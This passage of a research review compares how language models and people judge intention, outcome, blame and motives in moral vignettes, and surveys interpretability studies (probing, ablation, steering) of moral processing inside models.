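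Raimondi and colleagues describe post-training as introducing the effect, yet they also suggest that it amplifies "latent asymmetries" that the base model had already picked up from human text. In the first case, the example answers or preference ratings taught the model something new, whereas in the second, the base model had already learned to connect harm with intention and only needed to learn to answer questions. The base models showed almost no internal differences, which slightly favours the view that post-training introduces the effect, although the measurement used only the state at the last token and could have missed a difference elsewhere.

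### Swapping the training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and framing. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, a method they call cross-tuning. If the biases come from the instruction data, the two models should show similar biases after training on the same data. If they come from pretraining, each model should keep its own pattern whichever data it receives. The researchers did three runs with different random seeds to see how much chance affects the results.

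The two models suited the experiment because post-training had changed some of their biases in opposite directions. One was belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether someone accepts the argument for it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean the expected bias, both base models scored close to zero on valid arguments (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

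Across all the biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. The researchers conclude that pretraining mainly determines which biases a model has, while instruction data and chance affect how strongly they appear. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had trained on the same two datasets.

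A base model can score near zero on a test and still strongly influence how its assistant will score, so the moral studies can't establish that a bias came from later training just by showing that the base model lacked it. But the experiment used small models and instruction data, and it didn't test the side-effect effect. The commercial chat model that Cheung and colleagues tested was also trained on human preferences, and cross-tuning with instruction data can't rule out that this preference training added the biases they found.

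No one seems to have run the same control with moral vignettes. Raimondi and colleagues' results can't replace it, because their Llama and Gemma assistants differ in both pretraining and later training. A good test would combine cross-tuning with a second control, in which a researcher trains a base model only to use the rating scale, on questions such as how heavy an object is or how likely it is to rain. This would teach the model to use the scale without showing it any moral judgments.

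| Test | If post-training reveals the effect | If post-training adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Train the base model only on non-moral ratings, then give it the side-effect stories | A gap appears | Little or no gap |
| Train two base models on each other's data | The size of the gap follows the base model | The size of the gap follows the data |
| Remove moral judgments from the post-training data | The gap stays | The gap shrinks or disappears |

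An easier check would be to measure the base model's probabilities without asking for a rating. For example, a researcher could end the story with "He harmed the environment" and compare the probabilities of "intentionally" and "unintentionally" as the next word, then do the same with "helped". One of the two words may be more common, but that affects both endings, so comparing harm with help would still be informative. Word associations alone could also produce a difference, so the check would show whether the base model has learned some regularity, but not which one.

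### Effects that appear only after post-training

On the modest shared-processing reading, a model that gives human-like judgments counts as sharing the human function, whether it learned to do so in pretraining or later. An effect that appears late is therefore no objection to the reading by itself, but it is a problem for the main argument in its favour, that a model learns how people judge by predicting what they write. If a base model shows no side-effect effect even with prompts that suit it, predicting text was not enough to teach it this judgment. Supporters would have to explain why post-training brings models closer to people, and why the largest Gemma overshoots by so much.

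The text-statistics reading fits best if post-training reveals an effect learned in pretraining, since the pretraining text would already link "harm" with "intentionally". If post-training adds the effect, the reading can still be right, because the added data also include answers and preferences from people. But those data differ from the corpora in which linguists have found that "intentionally" mostly accompanies bad conduct, so the corpora would no longer be evidence about where the effect came from.

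The test-response reading fits effects that appear late, because post-training teaches a model which answers people approve of. Condemning Bill is an approved answer. But the higher ratings for beneficial side effects imply that someone intentionally brought about a benefit they didn't care about, and it is less clear why approval would lead an assistant to say this.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least, yes–no bias is also better explained by a habit of word choice than by a tendency to give the approved verdict. A chat model sees only one wording at a time, so "no" might seem the more cautious answer to each, even though the two answers contradict each other. But caution about the decision should lead to the same choice whatever the labels, and the model's preference disappeared when Huang replaced the words "yes" and "no".

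## How people and models weigh intentions, outcomes and motives

Models' tendency to answer "no" is useful to researchers because people barely share it. All three readings predict that models will often agree with people, so agreement is weak evidence for one reading over another. The readings disagree more about where models should differ from people, so a difference can be better evidence about a model than a match.

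### Four kinds of departure

A model can show the same effect as people, but several times as large. This may happen because the model gives the majority verdict, or the textbook result, on questions that divide people. If so, the exaggeration should shrink when the researcher asks the model what percentage of people would answer "yes".

A model can also lack an effect that people show, perhaps because the effect depends on something the model didn't learn from text, or because the model misread the story. Researchers should first check whether the model got the facts of the story right.

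Some effects have no close human counterpart, such as yes–no bias at the size found in chat models and the reversal of Llama 2's preferences when Oh and Demberg relabelled the options. No theory of human moral judgment would explain these effects, so they probably come from the model's training or the format of the question. Such effects can be mistaken for moral preferences. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) described models as more uncompromising than people about whom a self-driving car should spare, but the option labels account for many of those preferences.

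Finally, a model can reach much the same verdicts as people while weighing the facts differently. This difference from people is the easiest to miss, and it bears directly on the modest claim that models and people compute the same function.

### Four ratings and one correlation

Suppose that people and two models rate how much blame Jenny deserves in the welding story, from 1 to 7. The ratings are invented.

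| | Neutral act (no harm meant, no burn) | Accidental harm (no harm meant, burn) | Attempted harm (harm meant, no burn) | Intended harm (harm meant, burn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Model B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Model A's ratings correlate with people's at 0.94 and Model B's at 0.89. To see what each rater responds to, we can calculate how much the burn adds when the intention stays the same, and how much the intention adds when the outcome stays the same:

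outcome weight = ½ [(accidental − neutral) + (intended − attempted)]

intention weight = ½ [(attempted − neutral) + (intended − accidental)]

The burn adds 2 points to people's ratings if Jenny didn't mean it and 1 point if she did, so their outcome weight is the average, 1.5. Their intention weight is 4.5. Model A has an outcome weight of 0 and an intention weight of 6, so its ratings don't depend on whether anyone got hurt. Model B has a weight of 3 for both. The two models' ratings of an accident differ by 4 points, but each model's correlation with people's ratings would look like a good match.

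The weights also distinguish this problem from plain exaggeration. If a model multiplied every human rating by the same factor, both weights would grow by that factor, and the outcome weight would still be a third of the intention weight. This kind of scaling can't produce the weights of Model A or Model B.

Model A's rating of 7 for the attempted harm should be interpreted with some care, though, because it left no room to rate the intended harm higher. Its rating of 1 for the accident is better evidence, because it could have chosen a higher number.

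Model A might also have treated a question about blame as one about wrongness. Outcomes have little effect on people's judgments of wrongness, but they do affect blame and, as Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) note, the punishment adults think someone deserves. Asking about wrongness and blame separately would show whether the model distinguishes them.

People also forgive an unintended harm more readily when the injury is mild, according to *Which Matters More*. Young and Saxe (2011) argue that the rule "intent matters" may not hold for every kind of moral judgment. People therefore have no single pair of weights for intention and outcome that a model could match, so a comparison has to use the same question and the same stories for people and models.

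### Which details move a verdict

Nie and colleagues measured weights of this kind in 2023, using the 206 published stories they had collected. Experts marked which factors each story contained, such as whether the harm was avoidable. The weight of a factor was then

Δ = average P("yes") in stories with the factor − average P("yes") in stories with its opposite

For example, a Δ of 0.25 for abnormal events would mean that people were 25 percentage points more likely to call an abnormal event a cause than a normal one. The researchers calculated Δ for people and for each model on the same stories.

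| Factor in the moral dilemmas | People | Models of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is a side effect, not a means | More permissible | No model showed a clear preference |
| The agent uses personal force | Less permissible | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 agreed |
| The harm would have happened anyway | More permissible | ChatGPT, Claude 1 and GPT-4 gave this much more weight than other models did |
| The action also saves the agent | More permissible | ChatGPT and GPT-4 favoured actions that benefit others |

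GPT-4 agreed with people on more of the moral stories than any other model, but it leaned in the opposite direction from people on self-benefit and showed no clear response to the difference between means and side effects.

In the causal stories, people were more likely to name an event as the cause if it broke a human-made rule than if it was merely unusual. GPT-4, Claude 1 and an earlier version of GPT-3.5 shared this tendency. A later version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, showed a strong tendency the other way. Two closely related models can therefore weigh the same factor in opposite directions, which makes it hard to attribute the human-like direction to pretraining alone.

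Nie and colleagues checked whether the models had misread the stories. For each of four models, they took 20 stories on which the model had disagreed with people, asked it to explain its answer, and looked for misstated facts. A small model got the facts wrong in 11 of its 20 explanations, and GPT-4 got them wrong in none. GPT-4 seems to have understood these stories and judged them differently than people did.

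The weights for individual factors are less certain. The 62 dilemmas come from four papers, and nobody assigned the factors to them at random. In stories where someone pushes a victim with their own hands, the victim's death is often also a means to an end, so a simple difference between averages for one factor can include the effect of the other. The finding that people and models responded differently to the same stories still holds, but it is harder to know which factors they responded to.

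*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) avoids much of this problem by generating scenarios to a specification. Each scenario had versions where the harm was a means or a side effect, avoidable or unavoidable, and caused by action or inaction. People found the action less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was an avoidable means. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern more weakly. So GPT-4 did distinguish means from side effects once the stories isolated that difference, although this was a later version of the model. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.63 for permissibility but only 0.30 for intention, which suggests that they agreed less about what the agent intended.

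### Newer measurements of responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, covering 32 models. Its 7,639 questions are built around five factors that psychologists use to explain blame: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control over the outcome, and a duty to prevent it. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows and picks that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The model then rates each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

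Yu and colleagues found that models' ratings only partly matched the human ratings, and that larger models matched them more closely. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal representation of a factor, the model's ratings moved in the direction that theories of human blame predict. This is a weaker similarity than giving the factor the same weight as people do. In both of the invented models, for example, intention raises blame, but they weigh it differently.

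The study's human ratings came from two psychology experts, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed, so the answers may not reflect how ordinary people weigh these factors. The benchmark also can't show how much the outcome matters to a model, because every story ends badly and there are no failed attempts at harm for comparison.

The hindsight experiments by Almeida and colleagues come closer, since they changed only the ending of a story. Three models reacted to the change more strongly than people did, the reverse of Model A. But the stories didn't vary what the character intended, so the ratio between the weights on intention and outcome remains unknown.

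Models sometimes differ from people at only one step of a judgment. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models about patients whose own behaviour may have contributed to their illness. The models held patients responsible for the behaviour about as much as people did, but were less willing to say that a patient was at fault. The paper relates this to Malle and colleagues' distinction between judging who caused something and blaming them for it. A model could have learned how people judge causes and had their way of assigning blame trained out of it, although the pattern alone doesn't show that this happened.

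Models do match people in how they rank two influences on judgments of negligence. Lawyers disagree about whether people call conduct negligent because it was inefficient, meaning a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm, or because it was unusual. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated an experiment by Jaeger that varied both. People and models both gave more weight to what others normally do than to efficiency. This is a demanding match because economic theories of negligence predict the opposite, and a model could have learned those theories from legal writing.

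Models can weigh a moral factor as people do, but for a different reason. *CORDA* (2026) gave models a hierarchy of moral priorities. They followed it more readily when it required pulling a lever than when it required a transplant, where the harm is more direct. People also react more strongly to direct harm. But post-training teaches models to avoid output that resembles harm, and *CORDA* suggests that this learned avoidance may explain the result without any flexible moral judgment.

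### What changes a model's mind

The weight given to each consideration also determines how a judgment shifts when someone adds a morally relevant detail. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* started with 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. Each dilemma had up to three variations. One spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with family. The researchers measured how much each change raised the probability of choosing to break the rule.

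Nearly all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. So did the 132 people who answered a survey on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when family was involved (12 points), slightly less when suffering was vivid (11) and least when the benefit was explicit (8). Most models instead shifted most when the benefit was explicit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted more in response to suffering and family.

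The researchers also asked whether models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas shifted on the same dilemmas as people. The table shows some of the models, and its last three columns give the rank correlations between human shifts and each model's shifts across dilemmas.

| Model | Agreement on original dilemmas | Explicit benefit | Vivid suffering | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
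| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people least often on the original dilemmas, yet its judgments shifted most like theirs for two of the three changes. This supports the researchers' claim that agreement on a dilemma doesn't predict agreement about which changes should alter the judgment. However, only three of the table's 15 rank correlations reach about 0.45, the level needed with 20 dilemmas to differ reliably from zero. The table also lists only the best-aligned models from each provider, so chance probably inflated some of the correlations.

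A model's verdicts may also be too unstable to show how much weight it gives to intentions, outcomes and motives. In the tests on Reddit disputes, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that 54% of "no one at fault" verdicts and 51% of "everyone at fault" verdicts changed when the researchers altered the text, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed only the other person. When a model blames everyone or no one, a weight calculated from one wording of each story could be mostly noise.

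### What a whistleblower wanted

Wu and Dreher examined both verdicts and motives in their whistleblowing story, where five models broadly matched people's ranking of the physician's moral character. The human ratings came from two published samples. In one, 125 people read the events as if they had just happened in their own team. In the other, 742 people read that they had heard about the events later. Everyone also rated four possible motives: duty, wanting to help others, self-interest, and hostility towards a colleague.

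The table shows how much each rating changed, on a six-point scale, when the physician reported the fraud. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| | Character | Helping others | Hostility | Self-interest | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | −0.01 | +0.66 | −0.80 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | −0.20 | −1.06 | +1.74 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +2.60 | −0.15 | −0.73 | +3.62 |
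| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +2.15 | +0.49 | −2.76 | +4.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 | −0.31 | +0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.52 | −0.38 | −3.07 | +3.93 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they didn't think the physician cared more about helping others, and they suspected more hostility. All five models rated the reporting physician's wish to help higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. DeepSeek V3 is the most striking case because its change in character rating was almost the same size as the human one. A researcher who checked both correlations and effect sizes would have called it a match, yet it rated the physician as more helpful and less hostile than people did.

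Rescaling can't remove this difference, because no factor turns a change of zero into a change of 1.74. Wu and Dreher leave the cause open, listing training text, post-training, and how the models interpret the prompt and use the scale as possibilities. Admiring whistleblowers is also a socially approved answer, so the test-response reading would predict a similar result.

Wu and Dreher also estimated how the character rating varied with each motive, with the other motives held constant. In people, each extra point of hostility was associated with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most of the models, the change was between −0.07 and +0.01. The difference between people and models was statistically significant for four of the five models and just missed the threshold for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

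Wu and Dreher warn against reading this as a model reasoning from motives to character with the wrong weights. Each respondent gave the motive and character ratings together, so the data can't show that a person or a model first inferred a motive and then used it to judge character. Both ratings could follow from a general impression. Many model answers were also at the top of the scale, and variables that barely vary tend to have weak or unstable associations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty ratings didn't vary at all in two of the four versions.

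They are equally cautious about comparing the two samples. People who heard about the events later gave duty ratings 0.34 points lower, while the models' ratings moved by 0.07 points or less in either direction. But the samples also differed in age and recruitment, so it is unclear whether the wording caused the human difference that the models did not show. The analyses were not preregistered, and all concern one story.

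### Blaming a driverless car

People often blame a machine more than a person for the same accident. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available in 2023 do too. They first repeated two published studies, then wrote a new crash scenario. After swerving to avoid a car that suddenly changes lanes, either a supermarket's driver or a fully automated vehicle loses control and kills a pedestrian. They asked 259 people in China and, in English, the two models to rate blame from 1 to 10.

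| | Blame for the automated vehicle | Blame for the human driver | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |

Since the story was new, the models can't have memorised its result. GPT-4's effect is about five times the human one, partly because its gap in blame between the vehicle and the human driver is twice as large, and partly because its answers vary much less. The gap is larger because GPT-4 was more lenient than people were towards the human driver, while blaming the vehicle almost exactly as much.

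Chu and colleagues suggest that the shared bias may have different mechanisms in people and models. Earlier work offers several explanations for the human bias, including that people see a machine's action as more intentional. In one of the studies that Chu and colleagues repeated, Americans rated driverless cars' actions as more intentional than human drivers' in crashes caused by bad luck. GPT-4 rated the cars' actions as less intentional, yet still judged them more harmful and less morally right. Its harsher judgments of the cars therefore can't be explained by a belief that they acted more intentionally.

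The case for different mechanisms is weaker for the new crash, because nobody knows what caused the human bias in that case. Another common explanation is that harm by machines provokes stronger negative feelings, but people reported no more negative feeling about the automated vehicle (7.38) than about the driver (7.43). Chu and colleagues also found that the models' explanations mentioned none of the proposed human causes, but a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

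The wording of the question may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. For the new crash, the researchers asked about the automated system "and its manufacturer", but in the other version they asked only about the driver. A company can be at fault for a poor design even if its vehicle had no good option in the crash. In the repeated American study, where the question named only the car, GPT-4 rated the car as less responsible than a human driver in two of four crashes, and GPT-3.5 did so in all four. Both models often wrote in their explanations that the developers should share the responsibility. Asking about the vehicle and the company separately would show how much of GPT-4's apparent bias against machines is a judgment about the firms that build them.

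## What moral judgment looks like inside a model

A model's verdicts often don't show which details of a story it responded to. But if the model's parameters are public, researchers can examine its internal state while it judges a story. They can also change that state and see whether the judgment changes.

### Probing, ablation and steering

A language model gives words such as "good" and "wrong" different probabilities after "Comforting a crying child at the playground is" than after "Mocking a crying child at the playground is". Researchers have three main methods for studying what happens inside the model in such cases.

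Probing tests whether the model's internal state contains information about some property, such as whether a phrase is about a moral matter:

1. Run many phrases through the model and save its state, *h*, after a chosen layer.
2. Label each phrase 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, on some of the phrases. It learns a weight for each number in the state and a constant *b*, and calculates P(property) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))), where w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers.
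4. Test the probe on phrases that were not in its training data.

The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible states. The further a state lies along this direction, the more strongly the probe predicts that the phrase has the property.

Ablation removes a component of a model, often an attention head, and measures how much the answer changes. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. For example, a researcher measures how much better the model rates comforting someone than mocking them, replaces a head's output with zeros or with its average output, and measures again. Any damage to the model might change the answer, so the researcher also needs to remove heads at random for comparison. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, removed up to half of a model's heads and compared the effect with that of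 removing the same number at random.

Steering adds a direction to the state while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv

The direction *v* is often the difference between the model's average states for two groups of phrases. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α pushes the state the opposite way.

Only ablation and steering directly test whether a component or direction can affect the answer, because they change the model and leave the prompt alone. A probe can find information that the model never uses for its answer, and it may detect something that merely accompanies the property, such as the topic. Ablation and steering results can still mislead. Removing a head that the model needs for all language would also weaken its moral verdicts, and a large steering strength α can push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use.

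### Fourteen models and three possible explanations

Suppose some attention heads change how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They might respond to the moral subject, to the request to judge someone's conduct, or just to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested these possibilities on the base and post-trained versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

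They began with 73 moral pairs ending in "is morally". For each pair, they patched one head's output at a time from the better phrase into the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. Raimondi and colleagues had used a similar method on whole layers to study the side-effect effect. In each model, they then selected the ten heads whose effects differed most between the moral pairs and a set of neutral ones.

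The researchers then tested these ten heads on new pairs. Five annotators, who didn't know the expected results, judged which version was better and what kind of standard was involved. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
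| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Taste | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| No conduct judged | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought |

The models completed every phrase twice, once with "is morally" added and once with only "is" added. The score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "right", minus that of 14 negative words, such as "wrong". The gap was the better phrase's score minus the worse one's.

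Comparing the heads' raw effects would have been misleading. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the original moral pairs than on the neutral ones, because almost every head moved the answer more on the moral pairs. Liga and colleagues therefore calculated each head's share of the total for a pair:

share of head *h* = |effect of *h*| / Σₖ |effect of head *k*|

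If the ten heads respond specifically to moral content, they should have a larger share on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. If they respond to norms of every kind, the two shares should be about equal. If they respond to the word "morally", their share should fall sharply when that word is removed.

### The same heads for theft and bad manners

When the prompt contained "morally", the ten heads had the same share on moral pairs as on other norms (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, their share was smaller on moral pairs (ratio 0.90, 0.84 to 0.96), so there is no sign that the heads specialise in morality. Their share without the word was still four to five times that of ten random heads, which rules out the cue word as the main explanation.

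Ablation gave a similar result. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the ten heads' output with its average shrank the gap by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. In 10 of the 14 models, the loss was larger than for any of 20 random sets of ten heads. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark by other researchers, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

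The heads may not be specific to norms. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, without anyone's conduct being at issue. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. With it, their share was about halfway between the share for norms and the share for things such as harvests. Language models rather than people checked the extra pairs, but the result suggests that the heads partly distinguish what is good for someone from what is bad for them.

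The heads might also partly serve to produce words like "good" and "wrong". When the models instead chose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other norms. In the remaining models, it is unclear whether the heads contribute to the judgment or mainly help put it into evaluative words.

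The study also illustrates why probing can't establish a cause. A classifier trained on the output of the ten heads was 83% accurate at identifying which of the five standards a pair involved, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on the output of ten random heads did equally well, even though removing random heads barely affected the models' verdicts.

Information about the standard has a small effect. In seven of the eight smaller models tested this way, removing the direction associated with moral words reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and the gap on other pairs by less or not at all.

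Steering had the opposite result. Liga and colleagues calculated a direction from acceptable and unacceptable versions of the *non-moral* norm pairs. Adding it made all 14 models rate moral, normative and descriptive phrases more positively. The models therefore seem to evaluate a theft and a rude remark with largely the same mechanisms, plus a small additional part for morality.

### Features that follow a word

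Many researchers look for moral components with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to approximate a model's state as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction from a large learned set. A feature that is active for moral prompts and inactive for neutral ones can seem to be a moral feature.

Liga and colleagues found many such features, but most of the features' activity depended on the word at the end of the prompt. With "morally" added, phrases such as the one about the harvest activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without "morally", moral phrases activated them only 1% to 33% as strongly as before. These features are much better evidence of word detection than of moral judgment. Comparing ordinary moral and neutral prompts would not have revealed this.

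### Before and after post-training

Post-training changed the strength of the heads' effects more than each head's share of the total. On the new moral pairs, the shares across all heads in the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven models and at 0.78 in Qwen2.5 7B. On the original moral pairs, post-training reduced the summed effects by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B and increased them by 20% in Qwen2.5 14B.

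However, the two versions of each model shared only some of the ten heads with the largest differences: eight in Llama 3.1 8B, six in Qwen2.5 14B, and two to five in the other models.

When the prompt was just a phrase followed by "is", the 14 models favoured positive words for the better version in 94% to 97% of the pairs. Base models therefore distinguish good from bad when they continue a sentence. This makes it more plausible that they didn't show the side-effect effect because asking for a number from 0 to 10 hid an existing tendency. However, Liga and colleagues didn't test side effects, and they gave the post-trained models plain text instead of the chat format those models were trained to use.

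### Is morality a separate domain?

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Elliot Turiel argued that even young children distinguish moral norms from conventions. According to *Questioning origins*, he concluded that people treat moral norms as universal and independent of authority, and conventions as local arrangements. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that three-year-olds protest when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule but not a conventional one.

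Others see moral judgment as one use of a general capacity. In Sripada and Stich's account, a system for norms in general motivates people to follow them and to punish those who don't. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) compares this account with the one built on Turiel's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* covers a long debate about whether Turiel's distinction exists.

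The shared heads seem to support the general view, but Liga and colleagues take no side because they studied models rather than people. Even for models, the result leaves Turiel's view largely untested, because his distinction depends on whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, and none of the pairs varied this. A model could use the same heads to judge theft and bad manners wrong, yet reverse only its judgment of bad manners if the host allowed both. The raffle result also casts some doubt on the view that the heads form a system for norms, since losing a raffle doesn't violate a norm.

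The models did distinguish between standards. When they completed "is a matter of" after a phrase, the most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time. So a model can represent the standards separately and still use a shared process to reach its verdicts. Something similar might be true of people, in which case each side of the dispute would be partly right about moral judgment.

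### Directions for care, loyalty and sanctity

Moral Foundations Theory divides morality further, into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The evidence for this division in people is mixed, according to *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*. Two studies have looked for the division inside models.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the base and post-trained versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They combined published vignettes with new ones written by GPT-5 mini, for a total of about 200 for each moral foundation and about 200 describing breaches of social norms as a control. For each foundation, they subtracted the model's average internal state on the contrasting vignettes from its average state on that foundation's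 vignettes.

In every base model, the resulting direction separated each foundation from the social norms, by a modest 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. If both groups' positions along the direction followed bell curves of equal width, a random moral text would lie further along it than a random social-norm text about 55% to 69% of the time.

Yu, Yi and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates the moral structure and post-training "rewires" it. Post-training increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, but reduced separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

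The researchers also steered the models as the models answered a questionnaire about the foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the steered foundation's score rose and fell roughly in proportion to α. This count considers only that score, so a direction that made a model give higher ratings to everything could also pass. A second questionnaire, on general values, is better evidence because the researchers corrected its scores for that tendency. Steering shifted the corrected scores in the directions that theory predicts.

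*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a probe for each of six moral foundations on three OLMo base models. Each probe learned to distinguish moral sentences from closely matched neutral ones, and in the smallest model each reached 100% accuracy at some layer. Each test set had only 16 sentences, so the true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

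The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. The average cosine between the directions for the six foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For six non-moral properties, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, the average was 0.013. The foundations therefore have something in common, although each has largely its own direction. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the shared part could be emotional charge rather than morality, but did not test this.

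Yu, Yi and colleagues argue that the separate directions support moral pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct parts, over theories that reduce it to perceived harm. This inference is weak because tense and grammaticality also had separate directions, and that doesn't make them foundations of anything. A theorist who thinks all immorality involves harm can accept that stories about betrayal and filth have different subjects. A better test would be to remove a harm direction and check whether a model's condemnation of disloyal or disgusting acts weakens as much as its condemnation of cruelty.

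Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no such grouping, but there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the test could not have produced a p-value below 0.10. The most consistent pair was care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

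Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two moral foundations against each other, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain. The direction for each dilemma overlapped about 2.7 times as much with the directions of its own two foundations as with those of unrelated foundations, but about 88% of it lay outside the directions of its own two. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents the moral conflict itself rather than a verdict it has already reached.

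A simpler explanation for some of that 88% is writing style. The dilemmas are short narratives while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and the paper's own analysis suggests that style drives much of the difference. The probes also only separated dilemmas from neutral text, which doesn't require the model to take or withhold a side. Reblitz-Richardson also ran steering and ablation experiments, but calls the results preliminary because they had no random directions for comparison.

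### What finding a component would show

Every behaviour of a neural network comes from some of its components, whether the model is reciting the published verdict on the chairman or working out what the chairman knew. Finding those components therefore doesn't favour any of the three readings until researchers know what the components respond to and what else changes when someone alters them.

| What researchers might find in the side-effect stories | What it would favour | What it would leave open |
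|---|---|---|
| A component tracks whether the person foresaw the harm, in new plots too, and removing it closes the gap between harm and help | Shared processing, or an abstract regularity learned from text | Whether people use the same step |
| A component responds to "harm" near "intentionally", whoever did what | Word association | Whether word association also affects people |
| A component matters only for stories close to the published one | Memorisation | How the model judges new stories |
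| A component responds to signs of a questionnaire, and removing it shrinks the gap in experiments but not in ordinary requests | Test response | How the model decides which answer is expected |

The ten heads don't fit any of these rows, since Liga and colleagues tested short phrases and can't yet say what the heads compute. Their results count against a test-response explanation of very simple verdicts, because the heads mattered even when the prompt asked no question. Yu, Kong and colleagues came closer to the first row. They changed models' representations of factors such as intention, which shifted the models' blame ratings in the expected direction, but an abstract regularity could also produce that shift.

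A stricter test could use Cushman's welding story about Jenny. Researchers would use unrelated stories to derive one direction for whether a person expected a harm and another for whether the harm occurred. They would then add each direction to the model's state while it reads Cushman's story. If the model weighs these facts as people do, the expectation direction should strongly affect how wrong it judges Jenny's behaviour, while the outcome direction should affect blame more than wrongness. The expectation direction should also change the model's answer about whether the burn surprised her.

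That would show that the same facts influence the same judgments in the model as in people, but not that the model and people combine those facts by the same steps.

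## Emotion-linked moral effects in language models

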